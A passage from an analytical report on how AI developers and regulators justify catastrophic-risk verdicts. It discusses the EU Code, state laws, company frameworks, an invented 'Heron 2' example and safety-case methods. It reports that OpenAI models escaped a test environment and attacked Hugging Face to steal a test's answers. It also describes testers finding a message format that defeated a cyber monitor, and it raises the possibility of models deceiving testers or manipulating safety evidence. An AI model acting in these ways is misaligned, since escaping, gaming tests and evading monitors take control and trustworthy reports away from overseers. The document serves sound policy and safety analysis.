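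Small and medium-sized companies may also give less detail to suit their limited capacity, regardless of how dangerous their models are. A firm of forty people could train a model as useful to a weapons maker as one from Google, and its regulator would need the same argument. The firm could reasonably shorten the description of its management structure and keep the justification in full.

### American state laws

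California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that use at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

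The statute also applies to models the public never sees. Kodama and Chen explain that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement covers part of the period before release when the EU regulator has no Model Report.

None of these summaries has to contain an argument. The makers of Heron 2 could report that they assessed the model for biological risk, that it scored 41% on a troubleshooting test, that two outside biologists failed to get a usable protocol, and that the model does not cross their threshold. That would be a complete summary of the assessment and its results, even without the one sentence meant to connect the score to the verdict.

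A company can still make written reasoning a legal duty by promising it. The California statute requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, and Kodama and Chen put the maximum fine for a breach at $1 million per violation. OpenAI's framework under the statute, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If OpenAI released a model without that justification, it would apparently be breaking California law as well as its own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, is voluntary. Anthropic addresses statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so the policy's promises become enforceable in California only if those frameworks repeat them.

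SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer may not mislead people about its compliance with its own framework either. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

If Heron 2 had really scored 61% and the company knew it, a published claim of 41% would plainly be false. Reporting one favourable trial and hiding two bad ones would probably be misleading, since most readers would assume there were no others. The sentence about troubleshooting is harder to classify. The head of safety may sincerely believe that a model weaker than a doctoral student cannot help a beginner much, and a court might find this belief reasonable even if it is wrong. The company's defence would be weaker if one of the biologists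 had already told it that the model correctly diagnosed her failed experiment.

The ban thus protects readers from dishonest reasons better than from poor ones. It may also give companies a motive to explain less. A lawyer reviewing the Heron 2 summary would see that the statute requires the test results but not the sentence about beginners, which might later look misleading. The safest legal advice would be to delete that sentence. The good-faith exception protects reasonable mistakes, which weakens this motive but does not remove it, because a company that does not give its reasoning has nothing to defend.

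New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as broadly similar to the California law, but it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours instead of 15 days). The extra detail will appear in a company's standing policy, so readers can hold the company to more, but the company doesn't have to use it to justify a particular release. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. This makes the wording of the policies more important, because an auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept a vague promise.

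### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised to publish more reasoning than California requires. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must begin a Risk Report with the facts. It must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to examine and set out its threat models, the specific ways a model might cause harm. It must then give evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and discuss how well they work.

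The report must also contain Anthropic's "reasoning and conclusions" on each threat and on the risk overall. For each threat, the company analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, without discounting for the risk other developers already create. It says whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant threshold and, where this matters, whether it meets the safety standard it recommends to the whole industry.

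A Risk Report under Anthropic's policy must then explain "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the risks. The EU Code's measures on accepting risk and giving reasons do not mention benefits. A company could write in a Risk Report that its model adds somewhat to the danger of a pandemic but will speed up vaccine research enough to justify that danger. In a Model Report under the EU Code, the same company would have to show that the danger itself was acceptable under criteria it had already justified. Anthropic does not specify how it will weigh benefits against risks, or whether it matters that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Two careful writers could therefore accept the same estimate of risk and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader could not use the policy to decide between them.

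Anthropic must also use each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy cases in which it changed or departed from the safety practices described in the previous report, and how this affected the level of risk. The eleven months of contractor conversations without bioweapon filters are a clear example. When Anthropic has started using a high-risk model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. This is more demanding than the American courts' rule on changes of position, which does not require an agency to review how an earlier decision turned out.

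Anthropic has further duties if it relies on marginal risk and also determines that the absolute risk from such systems across the industry is high. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of keeping its models available or pushing capabilities further, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be moderate, it can argue from marginal risk without any of this analysis. Anthropic therefore decides whether these duties apply, although an argument that others are just as dangerous is weak unless the reader can see the comparison.

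### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI promises to document "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. The wording closely follows the EU Code, but the published framework leaves out the word "detailed" and the duty to describe how the company decided to proceed. These omissions make no difference in Europe, because OpenAI has signed the Code. They may matter in California, where the state can hold the company to the promises in its framework.

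OpenAI's rule for updates is also looser than the Code's. The Code requires a new Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools and resources are all unchanged. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". If one of these models began to deceive its testers without gaining any new ability, the Code would still require a new report. OpenAI's wording could allow it to skip the update, although the company separately promises one if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

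OpenAI's framework is more useful on how to read test scores. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because better prompting and software may later draw out more. It also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them does not prove that it has. The other texts mostly leave open how evidence should support a verdict. OpenAI's two rules are hard to apply together, however. If Heron 2's 41% is a lower bound, the score alone cannot show that the model's real ability is below 60%, so the company also needs an argument about how much better the model could do with more effort. OpenAI says that it adds "appropriate safety margins", but it does not explain how it sets them, and it calls the final determination "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

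The Code requires risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks and allows other criteria only for risks outside that list. OpenAI publishes tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. This may be right, since propaganda campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model. But without a tier, a reader of the published framework cannot tell what OpenAI would have to find before it considered the manipulation risk unacceptable. The published document summarizes a fuller framework that goes to the AI Office, and the fuller version may contain an answer.

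OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework continues alongside this one and covers cases where the company's practices go beyond what the law requires. Under the April 2025 version, staff prepare a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leaders. The report matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, gives evidence that they work, and assesses the remaining risk. This is a fairly good outline for an argument because it makes a route with no safeguard easy to spot, but the report is an internal document.

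Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also calls for argument. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, the company conducts a safety case review before external release, with a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Because the review begins only at that level, a rule like this would not require a safety case from Heron 2's makers, who concluded that their model was still below the threshold, even though their main difficulty was showing that it was. Google has signed the EU Code, so it must give the AI Office a justification whether or not a model reaches the threshold.

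### Where the texts set a standard of quality

The table compares what each text requires of the written reasons. New York's law is similar enough to California's to share a row.

| Text | Must the company give reasoning? | Standard for that reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice* | Yes, to the AI Office | "Detailed"; the standard of rigour applies to tests |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No, summaries and results are enough | In California, no materially false or misleading statements |
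| Anthropic's policy | Yes, on each threat, the overall risk and the benefits | "Direct, candid, and informative" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, in a documented justification | Some rules for reading test scores, then "holistic judgment" |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, once a model reaches a critical level | The risk must be down to a manageable level |

The Code's standard for model tests is the most exact standard of quality in any of these texts. Tests must have internal validity, meaning their results are accurate for the setting in which the company ran the tests. A large enough sample and repeated runs help to show this. Tests must also have external validity, meaning their results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Finally, they must be reproducible, meaning other researchers can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

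Heron 2's troubleshooting test could fully meet this standard without making the memo any stronger. External validity concerns whether the model behaves in the world as it does in the test. The memo's error was in the next step, which external validity doesn't cover: the inference that a beginner would gain nothing from the model because it troubleshoots less well than a doctoral student. The Code requires only that the justification as a whole be detailed, and ten pages on how the company scored the test would meet that requirement without addressing the error.

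Anthropic comes closer to setting a standard for the argument itself. The "strong argument" it recommends to the industry must meet a higher standard once models can automate AI research, because AI systems may then be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case and may be good at deception. At that point, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful examination of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Authors can see from this which objection to answer, which helps them more than simply being asked for a strong argument. But Anthropic does not define how strong an argument must be.

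There is a good case for leaving the standard loose, because tests become outdated within months and a detailed rule about acceptable inferences could force companies to keep using arguments that no longer work. But a general standard can still have substance. The American requirement of a rational connection between facts and choice has lasted since 1962, in fields as different as freight and car safety, because it does not depend on any particular kind of evidence. The AI Office could interpret the word "detailed" to include a similar requirement, since under the Code every measure must be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Even a long justification does not serve that purpose if it never explains why the evidence supports the verdict.

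Until the AI Office makes this clear, companies can meet the formal requirements with little thought. METR (2025) has released an example safety framework into the public domain, including a section on what a Model Report should contain. A template like this helps a small company include every heading, but it cannot supply the arguments. A company that fills in every section with standard phrases might look more thorough than one that writes two careful pages.

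Even the stricter texts omit some of the things that courts look for. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff can challenge decisions and feel comfortable raising concerns. But the measure on reasons for proceeding, which covers how outside evaluators influenced the decision, does not specifically require the company to report objections from its own staff. The makers of Heron 2 could therefore describe the biologists' work and omit the engineer who worried about web search. They would have to list web search only if they recognised it as a condition that could undermine their justification. The measure also does not specifically require a company to explain why it rejected a safer option. If the company judges that the risk of a general release is acceptable, it can leave out the option of limiting Heron 2 to vetted laboratories, just as the American regulator left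 out airbags.

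## Stating the verdict, its scope and what would end it

The Heron 2 memo opens with the verdict that the model does not cross the company's threshold for helping untrained people make biological weapons. A critic would struggle to prove this wrong, because the memo doesn't give the wording of the threshold, the version of the model, the uses the verdict covers or how sure the company is. If someone later made a weapon with a modified copy, the company could reply that the verdict covered only the app. A checkable verdict states these points in advance, so readers know what finding would show it to be false.

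### What the verdict covers

The verdict should name the exact model version, because developers change their models right up to release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours on a monitor that blocks dangerous requests to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. During this testing, the monitor was connected to earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the newer model would probably not change the results much. This is plausible, since the red-teamers were testing the monitor, but readers can judge it only because OpenAI named the versions.

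The setting a verdict covers matters as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks at the High level, it lists safeguards against malicious users for external release and safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. A verdict that one set is good enough does not establish that the other is. Access can also differ within a single release. OpenAI published cyber results for its later model Astra that reflect the access it gives approved security specialists, not the default product.

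A verdict should quote the threshold word for word, because a paraphrase can change its meaning. For AI self-improvement, the framework sets High at an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. The GPT-5.3-Codex card shortens this to "a performant mid-career research engineer", which leaves out the effect on the whole research staff and could describe the ability of one engineer. OpenAI's two tests for this threshold, reproducing code changes and diagnosing past research problems, fit the short version better.

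The verdict should also make clear whether the risk is small in itself or merely adds little to a large risk from other developers' models, because the word "acceptable" could mean either. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the company cannot clear a new model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same help. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

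### "Ruled out", "not shown" and "cannot rule out"

A company has ruled out a dangerous ability when its tests would very probably have revealed the ability if the model had it. "Not shown" means only that nobody has demonstrated the ability, which is also true of an untested model. "Cannot rule out" means the company has looked for the ability and the evidence is compatible with the model having it.

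OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a verdict, its scope and what would end it. OpenAI tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks to break into. Strong results on all three tests are necessary but not sufficient for OpenAI to treat a model as High capability. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, so OpenAI did not treat it as High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI's verdict that it "cannot rule out" High capability fairly describes these mixed results.

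OpenAI wrote that it could rule out High capability in self-improvement. It reported only that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The autonomy finding later became the centre of a public dispute.

The makers of Heron 2 cleared their model because it scored below doctoral students. OpenAI had similar evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex but continued to treat it as High for biology. That model scored below the median doctoral scientist's 42% on a test of published laboratory protocols, though it beat the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting.

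A company can rule out the need for stronger safeguards before designing them, but it needs to publish the level of ability that would call for them, or nobody else can check the claim. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company's published policy did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

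### Why a precautionary verdict needs less proof

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model required them. Under Anthropic's threshold, a model requires them if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks. In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 met the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic did rule this out for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released without these safeguards.

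The word "precautionary" slightly understates the obligation. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. If Anthropic could not make that determination for a model, the policy would seem to require the safeguards anyway.

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, though OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such a verdict can also be useful later, since OpenAI based its cyber safeguards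 on the live monitoring it had built for biology.

Weak evidence can be enough to justify safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the harm is a hundred times the cost, a company should apply them whenever *p* is above 1%. A few worrying test results can establish that, and uncertainty alone is enough to put a model above the threshold. To go without the safeguards, the company must show that *p* is below the same 1%, which takes far more evidence when good tests barely exist.

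Precaution still has drawbacks. On deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the model responses that OpenAI's cyber monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful, and network defenders need some of the same help as attackers. Imposing every safeguard on every model would make a company's products worse for little benefit. A company should therefore give some reason for a precautionary verdict, such as a passed warning test, even if it cannot prove that the danger is real.

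A developer that assumes as a precaution that a model has a dangerous capability usually also concludes that its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI had to reach that conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex after treating the model as High capability. In about ten hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single message format that could defeat the monitor. With up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests in a test set. OpenAI judged the remaining risk sufficiently low because such methods would be hard to find, its monitoring could still catch the people using them, and it could repair the gaps. The first reason looks weak, at least against experts, because the testers needed only about ten hours. The verdict therefore depended heavily on the claims about detection and repair, which needed strong evidence.

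### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows the two kinds of verdict, one after the other. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

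OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and acted without waiting for more evidence. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many of these workloads were still paused. The company estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

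The verdict changed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in a browser component, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

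This evidence is strong, though it does not match the criterion exactly. In its summary, OpenAI follows the first route to Critical, claiming that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but its published examples come from browser software and one operating system. The gap matters little for a verdict that demands more protection, though it would matter a great deal if OpenAI had used equally loose reasoning to clear the model. A more practical problem is that none of the three posts gives the date on which OpenAI settled its Critical standard for safeguards, so readers cannot check whether the work that continued in August was consistent with the promised halt.

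On the same day, OpenAI gave the permissive verdict that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a new round of red-teaming was still under way, and the detailed results were to follow in the system card. OpenAI had announced this verdict, the one that needed more proof, before it had finished gathering the evidence or published all of it.

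### When the criterion itself is in dispute

A verdict can describe the model precisely and still depend on how someone interprets the policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

The argument is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column for required safeguards, the High row for cyberattacks includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI read that phrase as a condition on the safeguards, so that a High model without such autonomy would not need them. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording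 ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law, and that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy and should have cleared up any confusion before release. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* counts the case as an evasion of the rules.

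The critics have the more natural reading, because the duty appears in the column that lists duties. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary by Zach Stein-Perlman, had already read the table the same way, though it said "probably". OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguard, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to sabotage anything. But OpenAI explained this reading in the same document that relied on it. It also used a finding that autonomy was "not shown" to justify omitting a safeguard, and it acknowledged that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on these risks.

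The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, but in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as 80 incidents of lost control, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published its separate governance framework for legal compliance. It describes tiers of cyber capability without attaching particular safeguards to each, so critics would find it harder to bring the same complaint under it.

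A similar argument followed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal a test's answers. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the threshold. He conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. In an August post, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, but it did not explain how the breach fitted the criterion.

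A company can prevent some of these disputes by giving examples of what would and wouldn't count before it runs the tests. If it discovers an ambiguity later, it should report the verdict under both readings so that readers can see how the choice affects it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have written that the safeguards were unnecessary under its own reading but were required, and missing, under the stricter one.

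### What would end the verdict

Even a sound verdict depends on conditions that can change. The author should name the findings that would overturn it, who will look for them and what the company will do if they appear. Otherwise, when there is bad news, the people who made the decision will also decide whether the news overturns it.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 if further study showed that the model had not passed the threshold. Readers can tell from this what kind of finding would end the precaution, but not what result would be convincing.

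A useful condition for ending a verdict describes something a particular person can observe. "Any group of users has access without the bioweapon filters for more than a day" is specific enough, while "new evidence of risk" is too vague. Somebody has to check the filters to know whether the first condition has been met, so it might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor access long before eleven months had passed. An end date is also sensible, because authors cannot foresee every way a verdict might fail.

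Under the EU Code, a company must update its Model Report when its justification no longer holds. OpenAI's examples of what could require an update are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. But OpenAI will not consider an update necessary at its six-monthly check if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the older model, and release plans can change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

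Anthropic's policy also requires the company to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model within 30 days, outside the regular reporting cycle. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself determines that the model is much riskier, so slow testing or reluctance to reach that conclusion would also delay the analysis. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a review of certain past decisions. That review would be more informative if the original decision had listed the conditions under which it would expire, because readers could then compare events with the list instead of relying on the company's view that the decision still looks reasonable.

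### Rewriting the Heron 2 verdict

The original verdict was that "Heron 2 does not cross our threshold for helping untrained people make biological weapons". A checkable version, with an invented threshold and probability, might read:

> This verdict covers Heron 2, version 2.0, for release on 3 March through our own app, without web search. It does not cover internal use, access for business customers, modified versions or publication of the weights. The harm is an attack with a known biological weapon. Our framework sets the threshold at a model that makes "an untrained person substantially more likely to produce such a weapon than a search engine would". We cannot rule out that Heron 2 crosses it, and put the chance at about 15%, so we will treat Heron 2 as having crossed the threshold and release it only with filters for dangerous biology. We judge the filters sufficient for this release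 on the evidence in the attached report. Other companies' models may give similar help, but we have not discounted the risk for that reason. The approval ends on 3 September, or earlier if anyone gets a usable protocol past the filters, if any group of users has access without the filters for more than a day, or if we add web search. The head of safety checks these conditions weekly and, if one is met, will limit access to vetted laboratories within 24 hours. We may relax the filters if a trial shows that untrained people do no better with Heron 2 than with a search engine, and an outside reviewer agrees.

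The new verdict is less favourable than the old one. The author had to choose between "ruled out" and "cannot rule out", and so had to acknowledge that one test score and four days of attempts by two biologists could not rule out the danger. One successful protocol is enough to restrict access, but relaxing the filters takes a full trial. The 15% is a judgment, and another careful team might say 5% or 30%. If the harm would be a hundred times as bad as the drawbacks of the filters, keeping them is justified at any of these figures.

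## Building the argument from test results to verdict

The rewritten Heron 2 verdict is that the model's biology filters are "sufficient for this release," with the proof left to an attached report. That report will contain the filter test results, and it also has to explain why those results mean the filters are good enough.

Engineers write safety cases to argue from test results to a verdict. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the method to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires contractors to provide a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for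 a given use in a given environment.

The standard does not define the three adjectives, but each rules out a different kind of bad document. A case is valid if its conclusion follows from its claims and its evidence applies to the system in question. It is comprehensible if the person who must accept the risk can follow it. It is compelling if it would persuade a competent but sceptical reader. For example, two pages of filter scores could be comprehensible without establishing anything, and a valid argument might fail to persuade because it runs to 900 pages and is too long for anyone to finish.

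The same standard requires the argument to show that the evidence is sufficient. It also requires a more thorough argument when the system would pose more risk without safeguards. Heron 2's developers could not justify a short argument by saying that the filters make the model safe, because that is the claim they have to prove.

### Dividing the claim

AI researchers began to take a serious interest in safety cases in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, one of the early proposals, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In their illustrative sketch, the developer must show that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could measure so small a risk directly, so the figure is useful mainly as an example of a definite objective. They also expect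 the developer to justify its capability thresholds, because falling below a threshold shows that a model is safe only if the threshold is set correctly.

For Heron 2, the top claim is that the filtered model does not make an untrained person substantially more likely to produce a known biological weapon than a search engine would. This claim is too broad to test at once, so the author divides it into smaller claims that can be checked against evidence.

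A first attempt might have two sub-claims, that everyone who uses Heron 2 goes through the filters and that the filters work. To check this division, the author supposes that every sub-claim is true and asks whether the top claim could still be false. Here it could, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters, so the case needs a third sub-claim, about theft. The table uses invented figures to set out the resulting argument in the claims-argument-evidence form common in safety engineering.

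| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence bears on the sub-claim | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses Heron 2 does so through the filters | A list of every type of account, and a daily test request from each | If the filters are off for one type of account, its test request will get through | The list omits a group of users, such as contractors |
| An untrained person cannot get enough past the filters to make a weapon | The filters blocked 2,970 of 3,000 dangerous requests; 60 untrained volunteers tried for two days each and none got a usable protocol | A weapon takes at least ten separate dangerous answers, and the company suspends an account after five blocked requests | Someone finds a wording that gets most requests through |
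| Nobody steals the weights before 3 September | An outside security firm spent four weeks trying and failed | The firm used the methods of the best criminal groups | A government or an employee has better methods |

### Why the evidence matters

Authors most often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument between them. Readers can easily miss the omission because the evidence looks relevant and they supply their own reason without noticing.

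The filter test's 99% success rate can't support a verdict without a further reason, because people can try again. Suppose each dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 63% for 100 requests. A patient amateur could still get past a filter with that success rate in a few hours.

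The two facts in the third column change what the 99% figure implies. If the company suspends an account after five blocked requests, an attacker gets about 0.05 dangerous answers per account on average (5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99). Someone who needs ten answers would have to open about 200 accounts. A critic can now see what the argument depends on. If a weapon took only two dangerous answers, about 40 accounts would be enough. The figure of ten matters as much as the figure of 99%, but the company measured only the 99%.

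The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) ranks arguments by how much the author must add to the evidence. Deductive arguments, in which the evidence already contains the conclusion, rank highest. Inductive arguments, which extend the evidence to new situations, come next, followed by arguments from expert opinion or customary practice. The calculation about accounts is deductive once a reader grants its assumptions. The volunteers' failure supports an inductive argument about other untrained people. The figure of ten answers is expert opinion, as was the staff survey Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6.

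Expert opinion is sometimes the only evidence available, and the ministry does not forbid it. Its guidance recommends that people with direct knowledge of the subject review assumptions that rest on expert opinion well before they receive the full report. For Heron 2, a few microbiologists could review the figure of ten before anyone based a release plan on it. The 2007 standard also requires the author to record every assumption and calculation behind a risk estimate, so that someone else can reconstruct it.

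The Ministry of Defence standard also requires diverse evidence, so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole argument. The two tests of Heron 2's filters meet this requirement fairly well, because they would probably fail for different reasons. The 3,000 automated requests might be unlike anything a real person would type, but the volunteers typed their own. There might have been too few volunteers, or they might have made too little effort, but neither problem would affect the automated test. A second batch of automated requests from the same supplier would have strengthened the argument much less than the volunteer test did.

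### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim could be false or its evidence could fail to support it. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, which requires the author to answer every known defeater. The ministry's guidance has a similar rule that people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them".

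The most dangerous defeater for the argument about Heron 2's filters is that requests may not succeed "independently". The calculation gives each request its own 1% chance of success, but real attackers learn from one another. If someone finds a wording that gets half of all dangerous requests through, each account yields five answers on average before the company suspends it, and attackers need two accounts instead of 200. This is plausible, since testers at the UK AI Security Institute found such a wording for OpenAI's cyber monitor in about ten hours.

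The company could not answer the defeater just by writing "We consider this unlikely." It could pay specialists to hunt for such wordings for a month and repair whatever they find, but a larger crowd might still discover others later. It could add a slower second check that reviews the answers the filters let through and suspends accounts based on what it finds. This is a better answer because it works even when the filters fail, but the second check is a new safeguard and needs its own evidence. The company could also narrow the claim by releasing Heron 2 only to customers whose identity it has verified, which would make it hard to get even two accounts.

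Other defeaters are reasons to doubt the evidence, without showing that the claim is false. If the engineers trained the filters on the same 3,000 requests they later used to test them, the 99% partly measures how well the filters memorized those requests. The engineers could answer this objection by testing the final filters on new requests written by someone else. If the company paid the volunteers a flat fee, some may have stopped trying after an hour. Offering a bonus for success would have been a cheap precaution.

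A team that has to answer only known defeaters can keep its list short by not thinking hard about what else could be wrong. Anthropic's contractor access went unnoticed for eleven months because nobody had it on a list. People who did not build the safeguards are more likely to think of such gaps, so they should be able to add to the list before the company decides.

### The doubt that remains

Some doubt will remain after every answer, and the author should state how much. None of the 60 volunteers got a usable protocol. If the true success rate among untrained people were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The result is compatible with almost one untrained person in twenty succeeding. If 1,000 people with bad intentions tried, 49 of them might get a usable protocol. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the company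 would need roughly 3,000 volunteers, all of them unsuccessful. The trial is useful, but the case has to rely on the account limits and the second check.

Doubt also accumulates across the sub-claims. If the company is 95% confident in each of the three, its confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. This arithmetic is good for finding the weakest part of a case, but it is poor proof that the case is strong. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any method of calculating confidence. The inventors of these methods usually support them with one worked example that gives a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

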